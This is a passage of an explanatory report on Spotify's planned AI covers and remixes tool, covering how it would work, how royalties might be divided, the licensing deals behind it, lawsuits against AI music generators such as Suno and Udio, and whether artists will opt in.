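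The shares recovered unevenly. They were back below $500 on 28 September, before the October results and news of a launch date lifted them again. According to Stock Analysis, after reaching their highest price in a year, they were trading in early December at about $630. That price was 32% above the close on 4 August and 8% above the price at the end of 2025, but a fifth below the June 2025 peak.

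## How will the covers and remixes tool work, and who will be paid?

The Financial Times report that lifted Spotify's shares at the end of October gave the fullest description so far of how the covers and remixes tool would work. The newspaper cited people familiar with the plans, and Spotify declined to comment, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026). Spotify has confirmed some of the details in its announcements and at investor events, but others come only from those unnamed sources.

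| Step | What would happen | Who has said so |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | An artist agrees to take part and chooses which songs fans can change | Spotify |
| Purchase | A Premium subscriber buys the tool as an add-on | Spotify |
| Request | The subscriber asks for a version, such as a folk song as a dance track, or a song as if another artist were singing it | Spotify for covers and remixes in general; the Financial Times' unnamed sources for these examples |
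| Listening | All Spotify users, free or paying, can play the result | Press reports of the May announcement |
| Playlists | The version can appear in playlists | The Financial Times' unnamed sources |
| Charts | Plays of the version count towards the original song on Spotify's charts | The Financial Times' unnamed sources |
| Royalties | Plays of the version earn money from the royalty pool, which goes to the artists behind the original | Spotify for the use of the pool; the Financial Times' unnamed sources for who receives the money |

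### From permission to a finished version

A song can enter the tool only after its label and publisher license their music to Spotify and the artist then agrees to take part. Hypebot's *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify’s AI Remix Tool* (2026) describes the artist's choice for musicians who release their work through Believe or its self-release service, TuneCore. According to StatementDog, Söderström told analysts in August that artists would pick which songs to make available, so a band could offer its old hits and hold back its new album.

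Permission will be harder to get for songs with many contributors. Tatiana Cirisano, an analyst at the music research firm MIDiA, discussed the problem in June in *Should fans be able to alter the music they love using AI?*, an episode of the American radio programme On Point. A pop song may have five writers and two producers, and some of them probably have contracts with companies other than Universal. Cirisano thought all of them would need to agree, and did not know how Spotify would arrange this. Spotify's May announcement referred to "participating artists and songwriters", which suggests that a writer could refuse even if the singer is willing.

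The two examples in the Financial Times require different techniques. To turn a folk song into a dance track, the software could keep the singer's recorded voice and replace the guitar with drums and synthesisers. To make a song sound as if another artist were covering it, the software has to generate a performance that artist never gave.

Söderström's description of the product as "real artists with real voices" fits the first example much better than the second. The second artist may have agreed to the use of their voice but did not sing the song. Spotify can still fairly distinguish such a cover from a track by an invented singer, since a real person has given permission and can expect payment. But a listener who dislikes synthetic singing may not care much about the difference.

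On Point's presenter suggested that fans might also combine two songs, change the tempo, or add their own voice, but Spotify has not confirmed any of these uses. Changing the lyrics could be especially sensitive. Cirisano knew of artists who would accept some new lyrics but not others, and gave the deliberately silly example of a fan making Billie Eilish, whom Cirisano believed to be vegan, sing about loving meat. Cirisano expected Spotify to limit what users could request and to launch with a small catalogue.

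### Playlists and charts

Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify and Universal Music Group strike landmark deal* (2026) reported that free users will also be able to play the finished tracks. A remix could therefore reach hundreds of millions of people who never buy the tool.

How widely remixes are heard will depend heavily on playlists. The Financial Times' sources said that Spotify was building a way to include remixes in them, but did not make clear whether listeners would have to add the remixes themselves or whether Spotify's editors and recommendation software would also promote them. Remixes that only listeners can add might circulate among a few friends, but if Spotify recommends them alongside ordinary songs, they could compete with every other artist's music.

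The chart rule would prevent a remix from outranking the song it came from. Suppose a song has 900,000 plays in a week and fans' versions have another 200,000. Spotify's chart would show the original with 1.1 million plays and would not list the versions separately. This would give artists a reason to take part, because a successful remix would push their own song up the chart. The rule would also make the chart harder to interpret. A song could climb because people liked the record, or because a large fan group had made hundreds of versions and played them repeatedly.

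The reported rule covers only Spotify's charts. The companies that compile national charts set their own rules and could exclude AI versions.

### When will Spotify release it?

The research preview that Söderström described in August relies on reinforcement learning, which trains an AI model on feedback about its results. A fan might ask for a dance version of a song, receive two, and pick the better one. Spotify would then adjust the model to make it more likely to produce versions like that one.

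Söderström said that the preview was the way to make the product good, "not a test of the product". The preview can start with a small catalogue because a fan of one band needs only that band's songs to say which remix is better.

He also called Spotify's 777 million users a unique advantage for this kind of training. Far fewer people will be able to compare remixes directly, because only invited users can make them during the preview, and only people who buy the add-on can afterwards. Other listeners could still provide weaker evidence by skipping or saving the versions they hear.

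According to the Financial Times, Spotify plans to launch the full tool in the first quarter of 2027 and could unveil it around the Grammy Awards on 7 February. The newspaper's sources said Spotify had not settled the date or the price.

Luiga was less specific at a Morgan Stanley investor conference in November. He gave no date when asked what still had to happen before the launch (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Spotify-CFO deutet Problem bei KI-Remix-Tool an*, MusikWoche, 25 November). He said that Spotify believed its product was finished but also needed artists to agree. He added that the company was in no hurry because it wanted a model that would last for many years.

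Spotify's reason for the delay had changed again, from an unfinished product in August to a shortage of willing artists in November. The software may well have improved, but the new obstacle makes the reported target of launching by the end of March uncertain. If the research preview has not happened yet, Spotify has only about four months from late November to run it, learn from the results and launch the tool.

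### What Spotify has not disclosed

In its May announcement, Spotify said that generative AI would power the tool, but it did not name the model, the price or the launch date, or explain how it would divide the money. When On Point asked for more details in June, a Spotify representative said that it was too soon to give any. Spotify and its executives have since explained parts of the design, but many practical questions remain:

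- Which AI model does the tool use, and which recordings did Spotify or its suppliers train it on?
- Does an artist who allows remixes also allow Spotify to train the model on those songs?
- If a fan asks for one artist's song in another artist's voice, do both artists have to agree?
- Can fans change the lyrics, combine several songs or add their own singing?
- How many versions can a subscriber make each month?
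- How will Spotify label the versions and credit the people behind the original?
- If an artist withdraws a song, what happens to the versions that fans have already made?
- Can a fan download a version or publish it outside Spotify?

The last question matters particularly to Universal, which favours a "walled garden", the music industry's term for a service where users can play the AI versions they make but cannot download them or distribute them elsewhere. Universal included such limits in its October 2025 settlement with the AI music generator Udio. Michael Nash, a Universal executive, argues that without these limits people could use an artist's music and name to compete with that artist on other platforms, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify eyes AI ‘derivatives’ as new revenue stream for artists* (2026).

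Other companies are less strict. Warner accepted similar limits at Udio, but its later agreement with Suno lets users download songs.

Spotify seems likely to keep the covers and remixes on its own service, at least those made from Universal's music. In February, Söderström argued that artists should want fans to make remixes on Spotify because their fans and "the largest royalty pool" were already there. The payment plan also works best if the versions stay on Spotify. Spotify can count and pay for plays in its own app, but plays of a file that a fan posts on a video site earn the artist nothing from Spotify's pool.

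Music Business Worldwide also reported in April on patents linked to Universal on artist approval, automatic division of revenue, and digital watermarks. A watermark is a hidden signal in a recording that software can detect, so it could help a label find versions that had spread outside the service. Spotify has not said whether its tool will use anything similar.

### How would the money reach artists?

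At the November conference, Luiga described two sources of income. When somebody plays a remix, Spotify will pay for it from the royalty pool, as it does for any other song. Spotify will also charge for the feature itself, in a way that Luiga said would preserve both Spotify's and its partners' profit margins.

The two sources depend on different behaviour. A free user who plays other people's remixes adds plays without buying the tool, while a subscriber who makes remixes and keeps them private pays the add-on fee but generates few plays.

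Cirisano suspected that most of the appeal lay in making remixes and that few of them would attract millions of listeners, but MIDiA had not asked people whether they wanted to hear remixes by other Spotify users. If Cirisano is right, the add-on fee will matter more to artists than the royalty pool, but Spotify has said less about the fee than about any other part of the plan.

Charlie Hellman, Spotify's head of music, told investors in May that both the original artist and the songwriter would share in the value of fans' versions. That would give original artists more than they usually get from covers. When a singer records "I Will Always Love You" today, the owners of Dolly Parton's composition earn royalties, but the owner of Whitney Houston's recording doesn't. If a fan used Spotify's tool to make a new version of Houston's record, Hellman's description implies that the owners of both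 the composition and the recording would earn money.

Performers who did not write their hits could therefore earn income from covers made with the tool. In September, Söderström said that artists from the 1980s and 1990s currently had to hope that another artist would cover or remix their songs, but that in future all their fans could do it. The tool could help some singers more than he suggested, because a singer who owns no part of the composition currently earns no royalties from even a successful cover.

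Spotify will also have to decide how to count plays of versions with small audiences. Under a rule it introduced in 2024, a track earns recording royalties only if it has had at least 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months. Suppose fans make 200 versions of a song and each gets 50 plays. If Spotify treats every version as a separate track, none reaches the threshold and the 10,000 plays earn no recording royalties. For the charts, Spotify reportedly plans to add plays of these versions to those of the original. If it does the same for royalties and the original has already passed the threshold, all 10,000 plays count.

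The money will usually pass through other companies before it reaches a musician. Damon Krukowski, a musician who works on streaming and AI policy for the United Musicians and Allied Workers, told On Point that Spotify does not pay recording artists directly. It pays the owners of the recordings, often labels, which then pay the artists under private contracts. American satellite and internet radio services instead pay through a non-profit, SoundExchange, which pays performers directly under laws that Congress passed around the turn of the century.

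Krukowski therefore doubts that the tool will bring musicians much money. His point applies less to artists who own their recordings, since they may keep most of the royalties. But if a label receives an extra $1,000 from remixes and the artist's contract gives them 20%, the artist earns $200, and the label may keep even that until it has recovered an earlier advance. Spotify has not said whether artists will receive income from the tool on better terms than their existing contracts provide.

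### Does a fan's remix increase the artist's share?

Söderström made his strongest claim about payment at a Goldman Sachs conference on 9 September. He said that a fan remixing an artist's song "actually increases the share of the streaming pool that you get". Whether he is right depends on what people would have played instead of the remix.

Suppose the pool for one month is $700,000 and listeners play songs 1,000,000 times. An artist with 10,000 of those plays has 1% of the total and receives $7,000. (This works out at 70 cents a play to keep the arithmetic easy, while real services pay a small fraction of a cent.) Fans then make remixes of the artist's songs, and people play those remixes 2,000 times. For simplicity, the artist owns all the rights and the pool stays the same size.

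| What happens | Artist's plays | All plays | Artist receives | Everyone else receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are no remixes | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | $7,000 | $693,000 |
| All 2,000 remix plays are extra listening | 12,000 | 1,002,000 | $8,383 | $691,617 |
| All 2,000 replace plays of other artists' songs | 12,000 | 1,000,000 | $8,400 | $691,600 |
| Half are extra and half replace the artist's own originals | 11,000 | 1,001,000 | $7,692 | $692,308 |
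| All 2,000 replace the artist's own originals | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | $7,000 | $693,000 |
| All 2,000 are extra, and every other artist's plays also rise by 20% | 12,000 | 1,200,000 | $7,000 | $693,000 |

In the second row, the artist receives an extra $1,383 and everyone else loses a combined $1,383. The loss is easy to miss because so many people share it. For example, another artist with 10,000 plays would receive $6,986 instead of $7,000.

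Söderström's claim is therefore true for a single artist if at least some of the remix plays are extra or replace other people's songs, but not if they all replace plays of the original. A remix can also help indirectly, since someone who discovers an old song through a dance version may then play the original. Spotify has mentioned discovery as one of the tool's benefits but has published no evidence of how often this would happen.

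The claim doesn't hold for artists as a group, because nobody earns more when everyone's plays rise in the same proportion. Söderström was talking about one artist at a time, so his claim wasn't false, but listeners could easily have concluded that remixes would raise musicians' income in general.

A version in another artist's voice raises a different problem, because it could reduce that artist's income. Suppose Artist A and Artist B each have 10,000 plays, and fans make versions of A's song in B's voice. If people play these versions 2,000 times in place of B's own songs, and all the royalties from them go to A, then A receives $8,400 and B only $5,600. Spotify could avoid this by giving B part of the royalties, but it has not explained how it would pay the artist whose voice is used.

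### Would artists lose money by staying out?

The same arithmetic shows why an artist might join without much enthusiasm. Suppose artists with half of all plays allow remixes, and this gives each of them 20% more plays without reducing anyone else's. An artist who started with 10,000 plays would then receive $7,636 by taking part or $6,364 by staying out.

If every artist joins, each receives $7,000, the same as before anyone joined. If all but one join, the one who stays out receives only $5,843. Each artist does better by joining, whatever the others do, even though the group gains nothing because the pool is fixed.

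Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who campaigns for artists' copyright, made a similar argument soon after Spotify announced the tool. He thought AI music made with artists' consent was clearly better than AI music made without it, but warned that if fans could share their remixes, these would flood Spotify and "drown out other songs", putting pressure on more musicians to sign up, according to Hot Press' *Spotify CEO defends AI music saying it's better than slop*. The opt-in rule protects artists from unwanted remixes of their own songs on Spotify, but remixes of other artists' songs could still reduce their share of the royalty pool.

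Söderström's sales pitch partly relies on this effect. In February he told potential partners that "the ones that move first will benefit the most". In the example, an artist who joins alone receives $8,383. That falls to $7,636 when artists with half of all plays have joined, and to $7,000 when everyone has. The early gain comes from artists who have not joined, so it disappears as they join.

The pressure will be strong only if people play a lot of remixes. If remixes added 1% to the plays of every other artist, an artist who stayed out would lose about $69 of the original $7,000. Many musicians might give up 1% of their streaming income to keep control of their songs. So if Cirisano is right that people will mostly enjoy making remixes, Newton-Rex's concern is less serious, but Söderström's promise of a larger share is also worth less.

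Streaming services usually divide a pool of money among tracks by plays, a method the industry calls "pro rata", and the growing number of tracks was already a concern. Goldman Sachs' *Music in the Air* (2024) argued that the method would need modernising because the number of new tracks uploaded to streaming services had risen 11% in 2023 and generative AI would probably speed up the growth. Spotify's plan at least sends the money from a fan's version to the original's owners, so the fan does not become another claimant on the pool.

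### Where would new money come from?

The tool could increase Spotify's revenue, and with it the royalty pool. Subscribers would pay the add-on fee, and some people might join Premium, or stay with it, to make remixes. Free users who listened for longer would also hear more advertisements, but this would probably add little revenue because Spotify earns so little from advertising to each free user.

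Suppose that in the earlier example every artist's plays rise by 20%, and new revenue increases the pool from $700,000 to $721,000. An artist with 1% of the plays now receives $7,210. The $210 gain comes entirely from the extra revenue, not the extra plays.

Spotify promised in May that the tool would give artists and songwriters income "on top of what they already earn". For the industry as a whole, that can be true only if the tool brings in new money and Spotify passes some of it on. According to *Spotify could make Premium subscribers pay $5 more a month* (Sharma, 2026), the fee would be separate from the price of Premium. It should therefore be possible to identify most of this money.

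The tool would need a lot of buyers to noticeably increase Spotify's payments to the music industry. At $5 a month, the top of the reported price range, a million buyers would pay $60 million a year. Even if all of that went to rights holders and none to computing costs, it would add only about 0.5% to the more than $11 billion that Spotify paid the industry in 2025.

A larger total would not guarantee a higher income for a typical musician either. In *Louder & Clearer 2026*, an independent analysis of Spotify's royalty figures, Hunter (2026) calculates that payments grew by $1 billion in 2025 while the average per artist fell by at least $217. Both can happen if the number of artists sharing the money grows faster than the total.

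Artists will also need to know how Spotify divides the fee. Suppose a subscriber pays $5 a month and $3 of it goes to rights holders, a split made up for this example. The subscriber makes two remixes that month, both of songs by the same band, while the average buyer makes ten. Spotify could give the band the full $3, because this subscriber used nobody else's music. Or it could pool every buyer's $3 and pay the same amount for each remix, so the band would receive 30 cents per remix, or 60 cents in total.

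The first method would favour bands whose fans use the tool only for their songs, while the second would favour artists whose songs people remix most often. If a fan made two remixes of songs by a 1980s act with a small but devoted following, the act could earn five times as much from them under the first method as under the second.

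## Is this the first legal way to make AI versions of real songs?

On the August results call, Norström called the covers and remixes tool "the first legal way to partake in this AI tailwind", meaning the growth Spotify expects in interactive music. This is not literally true, because Universal released an AI version of a famous song with the singer's approval in 2024, and YouTube began letting some users restyle songs with AI the same year. Spotify could still be the first big streaming service to sell its subscribers a licensed tool for full-length AI covers and remixes, but the tool has not launched and several rivals have similar plans.

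### Which permissions does an AI version need?

A conventional cover needs a licence only for the composition. In the United States, once a song has come out on record, anyone can record a new version without asking the songwriter, as long as they pay royalties at the rate set by law. This compulsory licence lets singers adapt the arrangement to their own style, but not change the basic melody or fundamental character of the song. It also gives them no right to use the original recording or to imitate the original singer.

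Suppose a fan asks for Whitney Houston's "I Will Always Love You" as a dance track. If the software keeps Houston's recorded voice, Spotify needs permission from the recording's owner, because US copyright law gives the owner control over remixes of the recording's sounds. If the software generates all the singing and instruments from scratch, it is less clear whether Spotify needs that permission. US law lets a new recording imitate an old one, however closely, without infringing the old recording's copyright, but Congress wrote this rule in the 1970s with human imitators in mind.

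The label could still object that the AI company had copied the recording to train its model. The singer could object to the imitation of their voice, which copyright does not protect.

In the United States, protection for voices comes mostly from state law. In the best-known case, Bette Midler refused to sing in a Ford commercial, so the advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. A federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that Midler could sue even though the agency had a licence for the song. Tennessee passed a law in 2024 that explicitly covers AI imitations of a person's voice.

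Laws differ in other countries. Britain has no general right to control the use of a person's voice, so a singer there might have to show that an imitation misled the public into thinking the singer had endorsed it. German law protects the voice as part of a person's general rights over their identity. In France, songwriters can object to a distortion of their work even after selling the copyright. An artist's informed consent would deal with most of these differences, so a service in 184 markets has a practical reason to ask for it.

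| Version | Permission for the composition | Permission for the recording | Permission for the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A singer's ordinary cover | Yes, often through a standard licence | No | No |
| An AI remix that keeps the recorded singing | Yes | Yes | Depends on the artist's contract and the country |
| An AI cover in the original singer's generated voice | Yes | Disputed, if the company copied recordings to train its model | Often, depending on the country |
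| An AI cover in another artist's generated voice | Yes | Disputed, for the recordings of both artists | Often, from the second artist |

The disputed entries depend on whether training an AI model on copyrighted music is "fair use", an exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. AI companies argue that it is, and the major labels have sued over it. Spotify can avoid this dispute if its licences cover training, but it has not published their terms. The clearest public statement about the training came in August, in Spotify's announcement of its agreement with the music publisher Kobalt. Kobalt's chief executive, Laurent Hubert, said the tools had "a foundation of ethical training", but he did not say which recordings Spotify had used.

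### What do Spotify's agreements cover?

Spotify has announced four sets of agreements for the tool. *Spotify and Universal Music struck a deal* (Cabili, 2026) described Universal's licences for recordings and publishing as the product's legal foundation. None of the later partners' announcements mentions both recording and publishing rights.

| Partner | Date in 2026 | Main rights | Whose music could be in the tool |
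|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 21 May | Recordings and compositions | Artists and songwriters who agree |
| Merlin | 4 August | Recordings | Artists who agree, on labels that Merlin represents at Spotify |
| Kobalt | 13 August | Compositions | Songwriters who agree |
| Believe and TuneCore | 20 October | Recordings | Artists and labels that agree |

Merlin's network includes 30,000 labels, among them Sub Pop, Warp and Domino, and Merlin puts its members' share of the recorded music market at 15%. Kobalt, the largest independent music publisher, was the first publisher to sign separately for the tool, according to PPC Land's *Kobalt songwriters gain paid Spotify remix income in publishing side deal*.

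Believe and TuneCore will first ask artists whether they want to hear about AI programmes at all, then ask those who do to decide separately about Spotify's tool. Hypebot also reported that each remix will link back to the original track and artist, which partly explains how Spotify will give credit.

Spotify's agreements have to cover all the rights in each song. Suppose a singer on a Merlin label writes a song with someone whose publisher is Kobalt. Spotify has a licence from both companies, so it needs only the two writers to agree. If the co-writer's publisher belongs to Sony instead, Spotify probably cannot use the song yet, because streaming services usually license each publisher's share separately. Sony and Warner both own large publishers, so the lack of agreements with them could also keep out some songs by Universal's artists.

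Spotify was still negotiating with Sony and Warner at the end of October, according to the Financial Times, and neither has announced an agreement since. Both companies had joined Spotify's general statement on AI music a year earlier. Warner has also licensed its music to AI companies, so it may be holding out over the terms rather than the idea. Sony has been more willing to fight AI companies in court.

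Söderström says Spotify can launch without deals with all the major labels. In Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify says it doesn’t need deals with all the majors* (2026), he points out that Spotify started without much of the world's music, and that the Beatles and Metallica joined only years later.

This comparison is only partly convincing. Someone who joined Spotify in 2008 and could not find the Beatles still had millions of other songs to play, while a fan who wants to remix a particular singer has little use for the tool if that singer is missing. But Spotify does not need every fan to buy the tool, and Universal's roster alone could supply enough famous songs for a launch if enough of its artists agree.

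### Are Suno and Udio illegal?

Norström's claim implies that the existing AI music services are not legal. Whether that is true of Suno, the best known of them, depends on the country and on whose music is involved. The table below is based mostly on Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026).

| Company or person | Position towards Suno |
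|---|---|
| Warner | Settled its lawsuit in November 2025 and granted a licence |
| BMG and Believe | Granted licences |
| Universal and Sony | Suing in Boston since June 2024, with a second lawsuit since September 2026 |
| GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany | Won a copyright case in Munich on 31 July 2026 |
| Koda in Denmark and SOCAN in Canada, which do the same | Suing |
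| Round Hill Music, a publisher | Suing for damages that it says could reach or exceed $1 billion |
| Jason Isbell and three other artists | Suing over the use of their names and likenesses |

On 9 September, Suno replaced all its earlier models with a new set called v6. Jack Brody, its chief product officer, said Suno had trained v6 from scratch on licensed music and data about users' preferences, with no data from Universal or Sony. Suno gives users two versions of every song and learns from which one they prefer. Söderström described the same method for Spotify's research preview, so Suno already has a lead in collecting this kind of data, though Spotify has a much larger audience.

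Nine days later, Universal and Sony sued Suno again over another 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). The labels say Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music, Campbell (2026) reported for Engadget in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*.

US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work, with the highest amounts only for deliberate infringement. If a court counted each of the 60,202 recordings separately, Suno could in theory owe between $45 million and $9 billion.

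Suno admits that it trained its models on audio taken from YouTube with a program that downloads videos. It argues that this was fair use and that the labels are misusing their copyrights, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). In June, Tech Times expected an important fair-use ruling that summer, in *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). But on 30 October Suno was still waiting for one in the first lawsuit and asked the court to pause the second until it came, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). A German court has ruled against Suno, but American courts have not settled whether its training was fair use.

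Even if Suno won on fair use, it could still face claims over people's voices, which are separate from copyright. In *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno*, Hetzscholdt (2026) compares two recent lawsuits over the music of Elvis Presley and Eminem. Both accuse Suno of large-scale copyright infringement, but the Presley case also accuses it of unlawfully copying his voice and likeness. Hetzscholdt finds the examples of Suno's output compelling, but thinks the courts still need to examine the claims about where the training data came from.

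Udio has gone further towards licensing. It settled with Universal in October 2025 and with Warner the following month, and Merlin lists it among its partners. Sony was still suing it in June 2026. Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reported that Sony then filed a second lawsuit in New York against an AI music company, probably Udio, since Sony was already suing it there.

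Licences can also lead to new disputes. The American Federation of Musicians, a union representing many session players, has sued Universal and Warner over the money from their AI settlements. Spotify's tool could face similar complaints. A drummer who played on a hit may have no say over remixes of it, and may disagree with the label about who should share the income.

### Who else offers licensed remixes?

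Deezer launched a legal remix tool in June 2026, before Spotify started its research preview. *Deezer launches a remix tool that does not use AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes the tool, Remix Lab, which lets listeners in France change a song's tempo, add reverb (an echo effect), or shift the track to another genre. It works only with selected artists, and both the artists and the rights holders have to agree. Deezer says it pays them for every stream of a remix.

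Remix Lab shows that a streaming service can offer fan remixes with consent and payment, without using generative AI. It probably cannot put a song into another singer's voice, but listeners who only want a faster version of a track don't need that feature.

Universal has agreed to supply a direct competitor to Spotify's tool. On 10 September it announced a remix platform with ElevenLabs, a company known for AI voices. Fans will be able to remix and combine songs and make what the companies call personalised vocal experiences, using only music from artists who opt in, according to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026). The platform had no name or release date.

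*UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform* (Angelo, 2026) describes such agreements as a way to turn AI companies from lawsuit targets into paying customers. Universal has little reason to give Spotify exclusive use of this idea when it can collect fees from several services.

Suno is also planning paid fan remixes, according to The Rundown AI's *Suno launches v6 with music partners and plans paid fan remixes* (2026). Its v6 models make new music rather than new versions of particular songs. KSL's *Suno releases new AI music models in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* describes this music as "inspired by" the licensed work of participating artists.

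| Service | What users can make | Permission | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify's covers and remixes tool | AI covers and remixes | Universal, Merlin, Kobalt and Believe | Not launched |
| Deezer's Remix Lab | Remixes without AI | Selected artists and their rights holders | Available in France |
| Universal and ElevenLabs' platform | AI remixes and combinations of songs | Universal's participating artists | Announced, no release date |
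| Udio's platform with Universal | AI music inside a closed service | Universal's participating artists | In development in September |
| Suno v6 | New AI songs | Warner, BMG and Believe, but Universal and Sony are suing | Available |
| Suno's fan remixes | AI remixes | Not announced in detail | Planned |

### When would Norström's claim be true?

Artists and labels have approved AI versions of real songs before. In October 2024, Universal, which later became Spotify's first partner, released a Spanish version of Brenda Lee's 1958 hit "Rockin' Around the Christmas Tree". Another singer recorded the Spanish lyrics, and AI software changed that voice into Lee's, with her approval.

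Spotify would also not be the first to give such tools to the public. In 2023, the musician Grimes invited anyone to release songs in an AI copy of her voice, in return for half the royalties. The following year, YouTube started a small trial of something close to Spotify's idea. Selected creators could choose from a few songs, describe a new style, and generate a 30-second version for a short video.

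If Norström meant legal AI music of any kind, ElevenLabs had offered it about a year earlier. It launched an AI music generator in August 2025, with licences from Merlin and Kobalt. Universal had also agreed to work with Udio seven months before its deal with Spotify, so Spotify's major-label licence was not the first either.

A more generous interpretation is that Norström meant AI versions made on the terms he had described before the remark, with artists giving consent and receiving credit and compensation. No service in the table yet sells ordinary listeners full-length AI covers and remixes of major-label songs on those terms. Spotify could therefore be the first, especially among streaming services with hundreds of millions of users. But when Norström spoke, Spotify had a plan and two licensing partners, so at best he was predicting that it would be first.

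"Legal" is easier to defend than "first". For songs whose owners and artists have agreed, Spotify's tool should carry much less legal risk than a service that relies on fair use. The remaining risk is mostly in details such as whether the contracts cover training, imitated voices, and every country where fans can listen.

### Does it matter that the artists are real?

On the August call, Söderström contrasted Spotify's remixes with "net new artificial music", meaning wholly new songs that AI produces. He said many people were sceptical of such songs, and that the songs would exist with or without Spotify. He said existing artists would benefit from fan versions of real songs only if Spotify was involved.

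A remix has an identifiable original, so Spotify knows whom to ask for permission and whom to pay. A new song from an AI music generator may reflect patterns from millions of recordings without copying any one of them, so even a company that wanted to pay the musicians behind it would struggle to decide how much each had contributed.

But the line between the two is less clear than Söderström suggested. Suno's v6 makes new songs with permission from real artists, and some artists use AI in their own new music. Both kinds of music can therefore involve consent and payment, and both can contain artificial voices.

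In a July opinion piece for Hypebot, *Is Spotify Guarding Against One Type of AI Market Distortion*, Kołodziej (2026) asked whether Spotify was protecting the market from one kind of AI distortion while making money from another. The criticism has some force, since musicians who stay out of the tool could lose plays to either kind of AI music.

### What are the rules for wholly AI-generated tracks?

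Spotify does not ban wholly AI-generated music. Under rules it announced in September 2025, it removes tracks that imitate an artist's voice without permission and tries to filter out spam, such as mass uploads and duplicates. It also supports a system for artists to disclose in a song's credits where they used AI. The rules allow a cloned voice if the artist has agreed to it, so they are compatible with the covers and remixes tool.

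Spotify has since become stricter. Hypebot reported in a headline on 20 October that Spotify had excluded 50 million "AI slop" tracks from its recommendations. Spotify describes its catalogue as "over 100 million tracks", but it has used that figure for years and the real total is probably much higher. Listeners can presumably still find the excluded tracks by searching, so this is milder than removing them.

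| Service | Treatment of wholly AI-generated tracks |
|---|---|
| Spotify | Allows them, but removes spam and unauthorised voice imitations, and keeps many AI tracks out of recommendations |
| YouTube | Allows them, but is excluding them from the money it pays out of music and Premium subscriptions |
| Tidal | Has announced a ban from 9 December 2026 |

YouTube announced its cut to payouts for AI music on 4 December. Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, endorsed it three days later and promised an optional badge for music made by people (Boles, 2026, *Suno Backs YouTube AI Payout Cut, Plans Human Badge*). Suno earns money from people who pay to make music, so it can more easily accept a rule that reduces their streaming income.

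Tidal's ban is the strictest of the three policies because banned tracks can't reach listeners or earn royalties on the service. YouTube's rule mainly removes a financial reason to upload AI music, while Spotify's exclusions make the music harder to come across by accident. All three policies depend on identifying the tracks correctly. A service that relied only on disclosure would identify AI tracks from honest musicians but miss those from people who upload thousands of songs to collect royalties.

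AI covers would also make the term "wholly AI-generated" harder to apply. A dance remix that keeps Houston's recorded voice contains a human performance, but a cover with a generated voice and instruments may contain none, even though a person wrote the song. A service could reasonably treat that cover as a version of human work or as an AI-generated recording. Spotify can make an exception for versions made with its tool, but other services would not have to accept them if fans could export them.

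## Will enough artists take part?

By November 2026, Spotify's main obstacle was getting artists to agree. At the Morgan Stanley conference that month, Luiga said that launching with too few of them made no sense because the result would not be a good product, Schwarzkopp reported. Enough artists had to join to give the tool sufficient reach. (MusikWoche published the remarks in German, so an English version may not match Luiga's exact words.)

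Luiga did not say how many artists had agreed, and called that a question for the labels. Schwarzkopp took the remarks as a hint that too few had. This seems a fair reading, since Luiga described the product as ready and spent much of his answer on the need to persuade artists. But Spotify was still negotiating with Sony and Warner at the end of October, which may be another reason he gave no launch date.

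In August, Söderström told analysts that Spotify wanted as many artists as possible but did not expect to have all of them. Neither he nor Luiga has said how many would be enough.

### Why a label's licence does not settle the matter

Spotify's agreements with labels and publishers cover only the artists and songwriters who choose to take part. Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, said in May that the use of musicians' names, likenesses and voices would be "all opt-in", according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. He said it was up to Universal and the platform to explain the technology to artists.

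Every contributor to a song may have to agree, so a few refusals could keep out many songs. If a song has six contributors who decide independently, and each has an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all six agree is 26%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 53%. The real odds are probably better, since co-writers may follow the star's lead, but the catalogue could still be small even if most musicians are willing.

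Covers in another artist's voice would be even scarcer if both artists have to agree. With 100 artists, there are 9,900 ways to match one artist's song with another's voice. If only 30 of them take part, 870 of those combinations are available, or about 9%. Remixes that keep the original singer don't need a second artist to agree, so a launch with few artists would limit covers much more than remixes.

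### Why are stars harder to persuade?

Spotify and Universal have been meeting artists individually. A person familiar with the plans told the Financial Times that today's major stars had been harder to sign up than some veteran acts, according to Music Business Worldwide. The claim comes from one unnamed source, and "some veteran acts" could mean only a handful, but it fits with Luiga's account. He said Universal was working to bring artists in, that the idea was new to them, and that artists think differently from finance people.

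Money may be part of the reason. Suppose a million subscribers buy the tool and $3 a month from each goes to rights holders, for a total of $36 million a year. A star whose songs account for 1% of the remixes would bring in $360,000 a year, before the label and co-writers took their shares. That is very little for someone who can earn tens of millions from a tour. A band from the 1980s with a tenth as many remixes would bring in $36,000, which could be a welcome addition to its royalties.

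A star may also have more to lose from a version that sounds bad or embarrassing, because many more people will hear about it. Artists can limit this risk by offering only some of their songs, but they cannot check every version in advance.

Losing a few stars such as Taylor Swift, Ariana Grande and Kendrick Lamar, who are all with Universal, could hurt the tool more than losing hundreds of lesser-known acts.

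### The case for older catalogues

Söderström has pitched the tool to artists from the 1980s and 1990s. His claim that remixes increase an artist's share of the royalty pool is more likely to hold for them than for current stars. A remix of a new hit may replace a play of the original, but someone who remixes a half-forgotten song from 1985 probably wouldn't have played the original otherwise.

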